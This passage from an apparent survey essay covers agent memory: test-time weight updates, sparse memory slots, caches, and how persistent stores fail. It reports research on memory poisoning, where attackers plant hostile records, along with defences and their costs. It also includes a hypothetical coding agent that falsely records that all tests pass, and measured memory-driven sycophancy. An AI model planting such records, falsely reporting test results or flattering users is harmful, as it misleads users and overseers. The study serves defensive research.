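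But selection changes what the model has to read, which can change what it does. In Feng and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini acted on a far larger share of the preferences it could recall when it was given facts extracted by Mem0 instead of the full history, although both arrangements reinsert text into the same stateless model. The objection is still partly right, because a record can influence only the steps at which it is in the prompt, whereas a memory inside the model could influence every step, as knowledge from training does.

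### Weights that change while the model reads

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a small neural network, $\mathcal{M}$, whose weights change as the model reads. The model turns each token $x_t$ into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, as attention does, and the network learns to produce the value from the key. Its error is

$$\ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t) = \lVert \mathcal{M}_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

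and the update is

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad \mathcal{M}_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{M}_{t-1} + S_t$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ shows how the weights must change to reduce the error. Behrouz and colleagues call it surprise, because it is large when the new token doesn't fit what the memory holds. The factor $\theta_t$ sets how strongly the surprise changes the memory. The factor $\eta_t$ carries over part of the previous update, since the tokens after a surprising moment may matter too. The forgetting gate $\alpha_t$ erases a share of everything stored. The model calculates $\theta_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ from the current token. To read the memory, it passes a query through the network without updating the weights.

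Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0 and has to learn the value 1, with $\theta = 0.25$, no carry-over and no forgetting. The first token moves it to 0.5, an identical second token to 0.75 and a third to 0.875, so each repetition adds less. With forgetting turned on and nothing reinforcing the memory, $n$ further tokens multiply it by $(1-\alpha)^n$. To keep at least half of it after 100,000 tokens, $\alpha$ has to average less than about 0.000007.

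Surprise is also different from importance. A random identifier in a log could be more surprising than the ban on writing to the production database, because the ban resembles many other instructions. The learned gates may correct for this, but only if training rewarded remembering such rules.

The best variant for long texts feeds the memory's output into attention alongside the current segment. This is still a kind of reinsertion, but of vectors instead of text. On three tasks that hide one item in 16,000 tokens, this variant scored between 95.2% and 98.4%, while Mamba2, a recurrent model with a fixed-size state, scored at most 5.4%. Without forgetting, the memory network's long-context accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.6%. The models had at most 760 million parameters.

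Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt Titans because Google had not published its code. The memory improved results over attention alone, but the complete model didn't always beat established ones. When they froze the rest of the model and updated only the memory on new text, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place after 50 passes. Their sequences were no longer than 512 tokens, and this experiment tested whether word prediction improved in general, not whether the model could recall a particular fact. The result therefore doesn't contradict the original retrieval scores, but it counts against expecting such a memory to keep learning on its own.

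### Better prediction without exact recall

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, train part of the model while it reads. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the method updates weights in the last quarter of the model's blocks so that the model predicts that text better. Earlier training prepares the starting weights for these updates.

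With three billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of context, the model predicted text better than a full-attention model and processed the prompt 2.7 times faster. But it almost never found a hidden pass-key at that length. The table gives the percentage of pass-keys found and the share of the text that the attention window covers.

| Context length | Share in the window | Test-time training | Full attention |
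|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50 | 46 | 100 |
| 32,000 | 25 | 24 | 100 |
| 64,000 | 12.5 | 13 | 100 |
| 128,000 | 6.25 | 6 | 99 |

If the pass-keys were spread evenly through the text, the model found roughly those still in its window, and the updated weights added nothing. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to compression, which leaves out details that seem irrelevant. The test server's address is an exact string, so it could easily be lost this way.

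The method also trains on the model's own output once there is enough of it to fill a batch. If the coding agent falsely wrote "all tests pass", the next update would make that statement more likely. Tandon and colleagues suggest training on filtered or rephrased text to protect against bad inputs, but they leave this for future work.

In *Titan-Llama*, Pan and Behrouz (2026) added Titans-style memory to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct without changing the model's original weights. They limited attention in the first four layers to short segments and used the memory to supply information from outside each segment. On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, accuracy was 23.9% with segments alone, 40.5% with the memory added and 43.3% with full attention.

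The later layers in that version could still attend to the whole text, so the memory didn't have to store all of it. When Pan and Behrouz restricted those layers too, the memory raised accuracy from 26.8% to 35.2%. On LongHealth, a benchmark of questions about long clinical documents, it raised accuracy from 15.8% to 32.3%, still well below the 54.3% with full attention. Their comparison with other efficient designs is less informative because its figures for those designs match the ones Tandon and colleagues published for larger models with different training.

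In all these designs, the memory resets with each new text, so it lasts for one session unless the software saves the changed weights. Tandon and colleagues' 760-million-parameter model has 88 million such weights. Saving them at two bytes each would take about 176 megabytes, whereas 128,000 tokens of text take up roughly half a megabyte.

### How new learning damages old

A neural network stores many things in the same weights, so learning something new can change an old answer. This is interference, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when it destroys abilities the model already had. Adding a text record, by contrast, leaves existing records unchanged, though the new one may contradict them.

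A memory with one vector of weights, $w$, shows how it happens. Its answer to a key $k$ is $w \cdot k$. If all keys have length one and an update makes the new answer exactly right, the old answer changes by

$$(k_{\text{old}} \cdot k_{\text{new}})\,(v_{\text{new}} - w \cdot k_{\text{new}})$$

In this invented example, −1 means that the coding agent must not write to a database and +1 means that it may. The memory holds only the production ban, so $w = -k_{\text{old}}$. The agent then learns that it may write to the test database, whose key overlaps with the production key by 0.8. The memory's answer for the test database is −0.8, so the correction is 1.8. This raises the answer for production by $0.8 \times 1.8 = 1.44$, from −1 to +0.44, which reverses the ban even though no record contradicts it. Larger networks can separate similar keys better, but they also share weights.

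Remedies for forgetting reduce the overlap between old and new learning, limit changes to the weights, or retrain the model on old material. Replay mixes earlier examples into new training, but the set of examples to replay grows with the agent's experience. Elastic Weight Consolidation penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which usually causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning but also less learning. Tandon and colleagues add a fixed layer beside each layer that changes, to keep training from overwriting existing knowledge.

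### Updating a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, reduce overlap by changing very few weights at a time. They replace one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million memory slots, each with a key and a value. Every token uses only the 32 best-matching slots in each of four heads. For each batch of new text, the software ranks the slots by

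$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the batch used slot $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of background batches, out of $|B|$ batches of general text, that used it. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that all of them used scores zero, because $\log(1001/1001) = 0$. If only nine used a slot, its score is its share of the batch's activity multiplied by 4.6. The software then trains the values of the highest-scoring slots, 500 in the main test, and freezes everything else.

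The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, using paraphrases of each fact. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions, where its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two. It used a different optimiser, but it still forgot less when all three methods used the same one.

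The new facts stay in the weights after the session ends, so this method provides persistent memory in the full sense. It requires a round of training for each fact and a model that has memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already trained models and also reports little forgetting.

The ranking protects slots that general text uses, but not the agent's own earlier memories. Because the background counts stay fixed, a slot that stores the production ban could still rank high, and be overwritten, when the agent learns a rule about the test database. Teaching the agent a thousand unrelated trivia facts is a mild test of this. A harder test would teach it similar rules with opposite answers, then check whether it still recalls the first.

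### Saved caches and learned prefixes

The software can also save the keys and values that attention calculated from a text and load them in a later session. For a model with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128, at two bytes per number, each token needs

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

A history of 200,000 tokens therefore takes about 26 gigabytes. The cache keeps everything the model calculated from the text for as long as it is stored, but a different model can't use it. Reusing the cache saves processing time, but the model still attends to the whole history, so dilution and context poisoning remain.

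A learned prefix is a much smaller set of keys and values, trained so that the model responds roughly as it would with the full text in its context. At 2,000 positions, the prefix for the same model would take about 0.26 gigabytes. The model has less to attend to, but the prefix must be trained for each text and can lose details. Pan and Behrouz's neural memory, which replaces part of the cache, cut memory use during generation by 24%. They also cite researchers on cache compression who argue that even demanding tasks don't always need every key and value in full.

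### Reading, correcting and deleting a record

The table compares these methods with a text store. Its entries follow from how the methods work, not from tests.

| Memory | Read a record | Correct it | Delete it | Trace it to its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text store | Yes | Edit the text | Remove the record and anything derived from it | Yes, if it links to the original |
| Weights updated while reading | Only by questioning the model | Train further, with no guarantee | Discard the state or rebuild it without the item | No |
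| Sparse memory slots | Only by questioning the model | Train further, at the risk of interference | Restore an earlier copy and repeat later training without the item | Only if the software logged each update |
| Saved full cache | Yes, if the text is saved too | Recalculate from the changed token onwards | Recalculate from the deleted token onwards | Yes, by its position in the text |
| Learned prefix | Only by questioning the model | Train it again | Train it again without the item | No |

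Deleting a fact may be difficult even when updates are sparse and each fact changes only a few slots. Lin and colleagues found that a fact's paraphrases and its question typically share between 100 and 500 slots. For one question, about how long a swimmer was banned, training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. Clearing all the slots linked to a fact could therefore damage other facts that use them, while clearing only a few might leave the fact recoverable. Questioning the model can't confirm a deletion, because another wording might still bring out the answer.

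In a full cache, each token's keys and values depend on the text before it, so removing the line "all tests pass" leaves its influence in everything the model calculated afterwards. For all these methods, the dependable way to remove an item is to rebuild the memory from the original text without it. A team that wants to correct or delete memories therefore still has to keep a text store.

### What deployed agents use

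Natangelo wrote in 2025 that users of deployed models can't change the weights during a conversation. The agent products of 2026 described in earlier sections still keep what they learn about a user in text files or databases. Providers widely use saved caches, but they do so to make repeated prompts cheaper. The fixed-size state in models such as Kimi K3 is used to process the current prompt and doesn't give the agent a memory of earlier sessions.

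Memory in weights remains mostly a research subject. *TNT* (2025), which speeds up the training of Titans-style memory, used models with 150 million parameters, and the largest model from Tandon and colleagues had three billion. *Decision Titan* (2026) applies the idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded behaviour. These experiments measure prediction, recall or task scores, so they don't show whether an agent would follow a rule more reliably if it were stored in weights rather than in the prompt.

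Serving costs may also slow adoption. Perrier and Bennett point out that one stateless model can handle many unrelated requests, whereas personal weights would require the provider to store and load a separate set for each user. For now, the coding agent's production ban has to be included as text in the model's prompt.

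## How persistent memory goes wrong

Deployed agents mostly store their memories as text and put some of that text back into the prompt, so each of the four failures of reinserted history has a counterpart in persistent memory.

| Failure of reinserted history | Counterpart in a store |
|---|---|
| Saturation | The store reaches its size limit, or a rewrite shortens it, and records or their conditions disappear |
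| Dilution | More records compete for a few places in the prompt, and the search misses the right one |
| Context poisoning | A false record enters the prompt again in later sessions |
| Loss of salience | The agent retrieves a record and can state it but doesn't act on it |

Persistent memory also causes problems that a single session rarely has. A record can become false months after the agent stored it. It can influence unrelated tasks, because the store separates it from the conversation where it made sense. The agent can base new records on it, and those records stay in the store after someone deletes the original. An attacker can use one session to plant a record that does harm in another.

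### A false note that outlives its session

If the coding agent's note that all tests pass is only in a transcript, starting a new session removes it, but once the note is in the store, later sessions can load it. Suppose the note has a 10% chance of causing a faulty release in each session. Over 20 sessions, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%.

A later session that relies on the note may also add a record such as "the release passed all checks", which then looks like separate confirmation of the note.

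*Hippo* (2026), which describes a method for learning from past attempts, reports a case similar to that of the false note. An agent had to find a user's repositories with more than 100 stars on the code-hosting site GitLab, but there were none. The component that wrote lessons could see the correct answer. It stored the advice to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold, but included no tested way to check whether any did. In three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A" although suitable repositories existed. It failed all eight attempts at each task.

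The developers later hid the answers from the lesson writer and excluded lucky successes. The new lesson explained how to sort the repositories and check their stars, and the agent succeeded in all 24 attempts. Because they made both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show which one mattered.

### Experience-following

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies how such errors spread in three agents that store past tasks with their outputs and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks, mostly using GPT-4o-mini.

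The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. It is also a correlation between running averages, which can rise together as the store fills.

A second test, on the driving agent, is more convincing. The researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced their outputs with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. When the agent had been storing everything, the gap between the original and corrected versions widened as it worked, so the errors in its store were making later outputs worse. Self-conditioning and contextual drag work in a similar way within one prompt.

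The table gives the percentage of successful tasks under four rules for adding records.

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Outputs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

On the first two tasks, storing everything was worse than storing nothing new. The strictest rule, which Xiong and colleagues call human evaluation, worked best but is hard to apply in practice. They simulated the human by comparing each output with the known answer.

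They then deleted records that the agent had used several times with poor results. With the strict check, this raised success by 1 to 4 percentage points. With the language model as judge, it lowered success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge sometimes removed useful examples. Even with an accurate judge, scoring records by past results is only a partial defence, since a false record can score well when tasks succeed for other reasons.

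Later studies extend this work to other agents but don't repeat the experiment exactly. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) selected retail tasks in which an agent retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was false. Over 60 runs, the agent made the corresponding error 50% of the time with the lesson and still made it 30% of the time without it. Removing the lesson raised task success from 40% to 55%, and correcting it worked even better.

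The type of error that lasts longest seems to depend on the model. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) planted errors in the memories of two small models. Errors about preferences persisted longest in Qwen2.5-7B, while errors about plans persisted longest in OLMo3-7B. Part of the effect in OLMo3-7B arose because follow-up questions changed in response to the wrong answers.

### Records that degrade with each rewrite

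True records can also become harmful when a model keeps rewriting them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

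The drop from 100% probably overstates the usual loss, because the puzzles were chosen for the model's perfect score on them. In a larger test of 33 puzzles, the average score over ten runs fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds, even though the model had seen the solutions.

In another test, agents based on four newer models managed their own memories and could inspect, revise or delete anything. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

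| Model | No memory | Best with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four agents improved at first and then declined. Zhang and colleagues write that every model fell to its no-memory level or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above that level. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck, so measuring from the peak exaggerates the decline. Comparing each agent's final score with its score without memory avoids this problem, and by that measure two of the four ended up worse off.

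To find the cause, the researchers varied what GPT-5.4 could see and change during each update. It scored 43.2% when it could rewrite old lessons and 50.0% when it could only add new ones. When it also couldn't see the old lessons while writing, it scored 70.0%. With the original solutions instead of lessons, it scored 76.6%. Zhang and colleagues consider rewriting the most damaging step. However, preventing rewrites raised the score by only 6.8 points, while also hiding the old lessons raised it by another 20, so early mistakes may do much of their damage by influencing later lessons.

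The decline happened because the lessons got worse. The model grouped unrelated puzzles together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, or fitted a lesson too closely to a few examples. Prompt length doesn't explain the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points.

Rewriting memory records could erase the coding agent's ban on writing to the production database. If one record contains the ban and another permits writes for tonight's migration, a rewrite might combine them into "production writes are allowed for migrations". Keeping the original messages as well would preserve evidence of the ban and its one-time exception.

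### Stale records

The test server's old address became stale even though nobody changed the record. Similarity search can't distinguish the current address from the old one, because both match the question about equally well. *StaleBench* (2026) tested this with real facts that had changed, such as a cyclist's team. Similarity search returned the outdated version 53% of the time, slightly more often than a random choice between the two would.

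Loss of salience can also affect a correction, so an agent may find the new fact and still not use it. *STALE* (2026) tests this with 400 scenarios and three questions for each. According to *TRACE* (2026), the first question tests whether the agent recognises that its old belief is outdated, the second is worded as if the old belief still held, and the third requires behaviour that fits the new situation. *STALE* reports that models which recognise an outdated memory don't necessarily act on the update, and that they often accept a question's outdated premise.

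Some records become stale only indirectly. Suppose the coding agent used the old server address to write a connection script, and then recorded that the nightly tests should use that script. The new address doesn't explicitly contradict the script or the record about the tests, but both now lead to the wrong server. *STALE* found such chains especially hard for models. A store therefore has to track which records depend on which.

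According to the survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), the software can replace an old fact, keep both versions, or wait for confirmation. Waiting is safest when the new information comes from an uncertain source, but the agent has to use the old fact in the meantime.

### True records in the wrong task

A true, current record can still do harm when the agent applies it to an unrelated task. In this failure, over-application, the record influences the action more than it should, which is the reverse of loss of salience. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of relevance. A user's liking for Sichuan food should not affect a weather report but may influence a food order, while a user's vegetarianism should always determine the order.

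*PersEvalBench* (2026) gives an example of the first kind of mistake. A user who refuses to see tribute acts asks for help choosing an anniversary restaurant, and the assistant recommends the "original" restaurant because of the user's rule about concerts. In another example, a user who once said she preferred female practitioners "if possible" urgently needs a dermatologist. An assistant that treats this preference as a strict requirement could delay her care.

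The coding agent could make the same mistake with a preference for short commit messages, the notes that describe changes to code. If it applies that preference to an incident report and writes only two lines, the report may leave out what the team needs.

Retrieval contributes to the over-application of memories. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems return records even when none is relevant. It also found, after adjusting for length, that models gave more attention to the retrieved memories than to the user's request. Attention doesn't measure influence on the answer, but the result is consistent with over-application. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) proposes testing whether the model correctly decides to apply or suppress each preference. This distinguishes a wrong decision from a failure to carry out a correct one.

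### Memory and sycophancy

When the stored record is a user's mistaken belief, over-applying it can become sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models the same factual questions with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer. The questions themselves expressed no opinion. With the remark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and its sycophancy rate rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports a similar rise in sycophancy, from 19.3% without memory to between about 37.5% and 44.9% with it. Irrelevant personal memories also changed the settings that agents chose in tool calls.

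Neither comparison shows that a store is worse than the full conversation. In Xiang and colleagues' benchmark, the full dialogue also raised Qwen3-8B's sycophancy rate, from 27.4% to 44.7%. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Recalling Too Well* and found sycophancy rates up to 40% higher with memory systems than with the full conversation. They attribute this mainly to extraction, which often kept the user's misconception and dropped the correction that followed. The coding agent's store, for example, might keep "the user thinks the database is slow" and lose the agent's finding that the network was at fault.

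*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found larger increases in agreement with condensed profiles than with past conversations in three models. For Claude Sonnet 4, agreement rose 33% with profiles and 2% with conversations. But Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with conversations and not significantly so with profiles, and GPT-5.1 was an exception to the general increase in agreement. Developers therefore have to test their own combination of model and memory.

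### Hostile records

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a harmful record in an agent's memory store. The attacker doesn't need access to the database, because agents also store information from users, tools and other agents. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases, running each case with and without hostile records in the store. Without defences, the hostile records produced the attacker's intended answer in 62.6% of cases on average. The rate was between 55% and 67% for every model, including GPT-5.

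Some records were harmful on their own, others only in combination, and others only in a particular later situation. Those that depended on a later situation succeeded most often, at 76.7%, compared with 45.4% for those harmful on their own. A record that looks harmless until much later is hard to catch with a check made when it is saved.

Gao and colleagues also tested the memory systems Mem0 and MemGPT with stores of 50, 200 and 500 records, using Qwen3-32B and GPT-5. Going from 50 to 500 records lowered the corruption rate by 11 to 25 percentage points, but 39% to 44% of the answers were still corrupted. Accuracy without an attack also fell, by 1.4 to 7.6 points. Both drops are consistent with dilution at the search step, where the added records can crowd out useful memories as well as hostile ones.

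The search method also made a large difference. The Mem0 figures come from a search that matches both keywords and meaning. With search by meaning alone, corruption at 500 records was about 21%, and accuracy without an attack was higher at every store size.

These rates don't measure how often an agent would be corrupted in ordinary use, because every test question was designed to involve the hostile record. The scoring program, which compares words, may also overstate the damage somewhat. In a check of 800 responses, it flagged all 193 that two people agreed were corrupted, but also 63 that they found ambiguous.

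### What the defences cost

Gao and colleagues measured several defences by how much corruption they prevented and how much accuracy they cost. The table gives percentages.

| Defence | Correct without an attack | Corrupted under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 62.6 |
| Ranking records by the reliability of their source | 94.0 | 52.4 |
| Checking new records for consistency | 93.7 | 20.1 |
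| A language model judging new records | 93.8 | 17.8 |
| Combined checks at writing and retrieval | 93.8 | 10.7 |
| Rejecting text that a language model finds unexpected | 61.3 | 58.6 |

**Recording sources** takes little storage, but ranking records by source helped least of the defences that preserved accuracy. A trusted source can still supply a false record, as when the coding agent writes its own note about the tests. Ranking the agent's statements lower would reduce the influence of that note, but also of the agent's correct reports of what it has already tried. Recording a source is mainly useful because someone can check the record against it.

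**Validation before writing** was far more effective and lowered accuracy by less than one point in most versions. The filter in the last row, however, removed a third of the correct answers and stopped almost no attacks. Gao and colleagues warn that strict filters may also block harmless but unusual memories. For example, a consistency check could reject the test server's new address because it contradicts the old one. Running the full suite before storing the note about the tests would take time but lose no useful memories. No such test exists for the production ban, so the software can only confirm that an authorised user stated it.

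**Expiry** of rarely retrieved records shrank the stores by 60% to 85% in Xiong and colleagues' experiments and lowered success by at most 1.5 points. But average success barely reflects the loss of rare, important rules such as the production ban, which this policy would delete early. It would also keep a false note that the agent retrieves every day. Setting an end date works better when one is known, as with the one-night permission to write to production.

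**Human review** discards the fewest useful memories if the reviewers know the right answers, but it takes a lot of time. The health-record agent produced about 2,300 new records when it stored everything, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 77 hours. A team could review only standing rules, permissions and claims that a release depends on, but errors in other records could then go unnoticed.

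**Rollback** works well when someone knows which record is false and nothing else depends on it. When Gao and colleagues deleted the hostile records and repeated the search, more than 90% of the corrupted answers became correct. An agent that has used a false record for weeks is harder to repair. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty rule shapes the agent's actions, and how the agent may then derive the same rule again from the record of those actions. Deleting the first rule doesn't undo this. The paper reports associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, which is weaker evidence than deleting the first rule and testing whether it returns.

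Restoring an old copy of the whole store removes everything derived from the error, along with everything else the agent has learned since. If the coding agent stored the false note in session 4 and the team finds it in session 20, 16 sessions of memories are lost. *PACMI* (2026) proposes following the links between records and invalidating only the records that depend on the false one. Some errors remain if links are missing, and valid records are discarded if the software follows the links too broadly.

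Wang and colleagues avoid storing derived rules. Their agent keeps its past attempts and their outcomes, writes guidance for each new task, and discards that guidance afterwards. This approach beat a store containing both attempts and rules in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. It leaves fewer derived records to roll back, but faulty actions stay among the past attempts. The agent would also need to store standing instructions, such as the production ban, separately.

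## Full history against memory systems: recall, cost and action

A memory store adds its own risks, so a developer needs a reason to use one instead of putting the full history back into the prompt. The store might lead to better answers, cost less or hold more than the context window can. Most published comparisons rely on recall tests, which score the agent's answers to questions about the past. A few also test whether the agent acts correctly on earlier events.

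### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

The ten conversations in LoCoMo are between pairs of invented people. Language models wrote the dialogue from a personality and a timeline of events for each person, and human annotators corrected it. Each conversation has about 20 to 30 sessions but averages only 16,000 tokens, so it fits easily into a current context window. Some of the 1,986 questions ask for a single fact, while others require several facts, the date of an event or some general knowledge. The remaining 446 are adversarial questions about things that never happened, and vendors usually leave these questions out.

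LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of 100,000 tokens or more. Each history mixes the sessions that contain the evidence with unrelated chats between a user and an assistant. The questions test whether a system can find a fact, combine information from several sessions, reason about time, use the latest version of a fact that changed, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the information.

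Some studies score an answer by F1, which measures how many words it shares with a reference answer. Most newer ones have a language model judge whether the two agree. These methods can give very different scores. On one group of LoCoMo questions, Daftari and colleagues report an F1 of 54.8 and a judge's score of 85.9 for the same system, Cognis. Judges also follow different instructions, and the judge in that study accepts some answers about time that are off by one.

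### What a fact store loses and saves

In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) compared full history with a memory store built on the open-source version of Mem0. A small model, GPT-5-nano, extracted facts from each conversation. For every question, the software retrieved the 20 most similar facts and passed them to GPT-5-mini, which wrote the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

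| Benchmark and average history | Fact store, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, 16,000 tokens | 57.7 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| PersonaMem v2, 23,000 tokens | 62.5 | 69.8 | 60.5 |
| LongMemEval, 101,600 tokens | 49.0 | 82.4 | 48.2 |

With the same answer model, the full history scored higher on all three benchmarks. The gap was smallest on PersonaMem v2 because it asks about users' preferences and habits, which are easy to write down as short facts. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and a judge may favour its own family of models. That can't explain the gap between the first two columns, since GPT-5-mini wrote both sets of answers.

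On LongMemEval, extraction cut each history from about 101,600 tokens to 2,900. One user said she did yoga twice a week and later changed this to three times, but the store kept only the first figure. When asked how many days had passed between two museum visits, the model answered zero instead of seven. The store had recorded an interest in art-themed day trips but not the dates.

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit attribute the gap to this compression. The search may also be responsible, because a typical store held about 200 facts and only 20 reached the model. Giving the model the whole store would have shown how much of the loss came from extraction and how much from the search. At GPT-5-mini's prices, this would have added about a twentieth of a cent per question.

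The store does save money if the user asks enough questions. For $N$ questions about a LongMemEval history, the costs in dollars are roughly

$$C_{\text{store}} = 0.0437 + 0.0013N, \qquad C_{\text{full}} = 0.0265 + 0.0036\,(N-1)$$

The store has an upfront extraction cost, after which each question is cheap. With full history, the first question costs the most, and caching then cuts the price of the repeated text by 90%. The store becomes cheaper overall at the tenth question and saves 26% by the twentieth. Breaking even takes 13 questions with a history of 30,000 tokens and still takes nine with 500,000, because extraction also costs more for a longer history.

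These figures do not account for wrong answers. At the LongMemEval accuracies, 20 questions would yield about 16 correct answers with full history and 10 with the store. Full history would cost 0.57 cents per correct answer and the store 0.71 cents. The store would become cheaper per correct answer only after about 37 questions.

The result also depends on the cache. If a user returns after the cache expires, the provider charges full price for the whole history again. If that happened with every question, the store would be cheaper from the second question on. An assistant used once a day is closer to this case than to the one in the formula. The formula also assumes that the history stops growing, but a working agent keeps adding text, so extraction costs continue.

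### Vendors' claims that memory wins

Wang and colleagues, who work for MemVerge, which makes MemMachine, write that memory systems beat full history on LoCoMo even though the conversations fit in the context window. They cite the 2024 paper that introduced LoCoMo, but their own results with a newer model don't support the claim. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on LoCoMo and three other benchmarks.

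| Benchmark | Answer model | MemMachine | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | GPT-5-mini | 90.5 | 91.7 |
| HotpotQA, hard questions | GPT-5-mini | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| EpBench | GPT-5-mini | 73.4 | 77.5 |
| EpBench | GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 50.1 |
| MRCR | GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 32.3 |

Another version of MemMachine uses a language model to plan its searches. It changed the winner only on HotpotQA, where it beat full history by 0.2 points.

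EpBench tests recall of events in long invented stories. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini raised the full-history score by 27 points and MemMachine's by only 2, so full history overtook MemMachine. A weaker model therefore gains much more from a short, selected prompt than a stronger one does. The LongMemEval results are consistent with this, since GPT-OSS-120B with the full history did no better than GPT-5-mini with a fact store.

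Even a newer model can do badly with the full history, as GPT-5.2 did on MRCR. In this test, one conversation contains many similar requests, and the model has to give the response to a particular one. GPT-5.2 probably did badly because the prompt contained so many near matches. Material that resembles the right answer also caused the most difficulty in the dilution experiments.

The vendor and the cost study report similar LoCoMo scores for full history with GPT-5-mini, 91.7% and 92.9%, although they used different judges. They tested different memory systems, and those scores are far apart, at 90.5% for MemMachine and 57.7% for the Mem0 store. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit list all 1,986 questions, while MemVerge scored only the 1,540 that aren't adversarial, but this can't explain the whole gap. Even if the Mem0 store had failed every adversarial question, it would have answered only 74%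 of the others correctly.

A more likely cause of the difference is that MemMachine keeps every message, whereas the other store held only what a small, cheap model had extracted. Prompt tuning has too small an effect to explain it. Wang and colleagues found that tuning the prompts of their planning version added about 4 to 6 points, which could reverse MemMachine's one-point deficit on LoCoMo but wouldn't close a gap of 33 points.

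On LongMemEval, the evidence for a good memory system is stronger. MemMachine reached 93.0% with GPT-5-mini, about ten points above the cost study's full-history result with the same answer model. Wang and colleagues chose their best configuration on the same 500 questions they used to score it, but this made little difference, since retrieving fewer messages still gave 92.2%. The two studies also used different prompts and judges, so confirming the lead would require running both approaches with the same prompt and judge. Still, it is plausible that when the history reaches 100,000 tokens, even GPT-5-mini does better with a selection of the original messages than with all of them.

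Lyzr's Cognis scored up to 92.4% on LongMemEval. On LoCoMo, Daftari and colleagues compare it with 11 other systems and report that it had the highest F1 on every question type. Their main comparison doesn't include a full-history run, so it provides little evidence on whether memory beats full history. Their LongMemEval chart also favours Cognis, because it shows Cognis's best result across several answer models, while the rival systems all use GPT-4.1.

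### Recent turns are not the full history

*AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) tested five ways of managing memory on 491 questions from three datasets. On 200 LoCoMo questions, semantic search found 57.3% of the relevant evidence within its first five results. The other four methods (summaries, an entity graph, a window of recent turns, and a window of recent turns with web search) each found 0.5% or less.

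This is a strong result for search, but Cherif didn't compare it with full history. The window held only the last 16 turns, or about 300 tokens, so the experiment shows the effect of saturation when the window is tiny. An entire LoCoMo conversation would have fitted into the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that wrote the answers.

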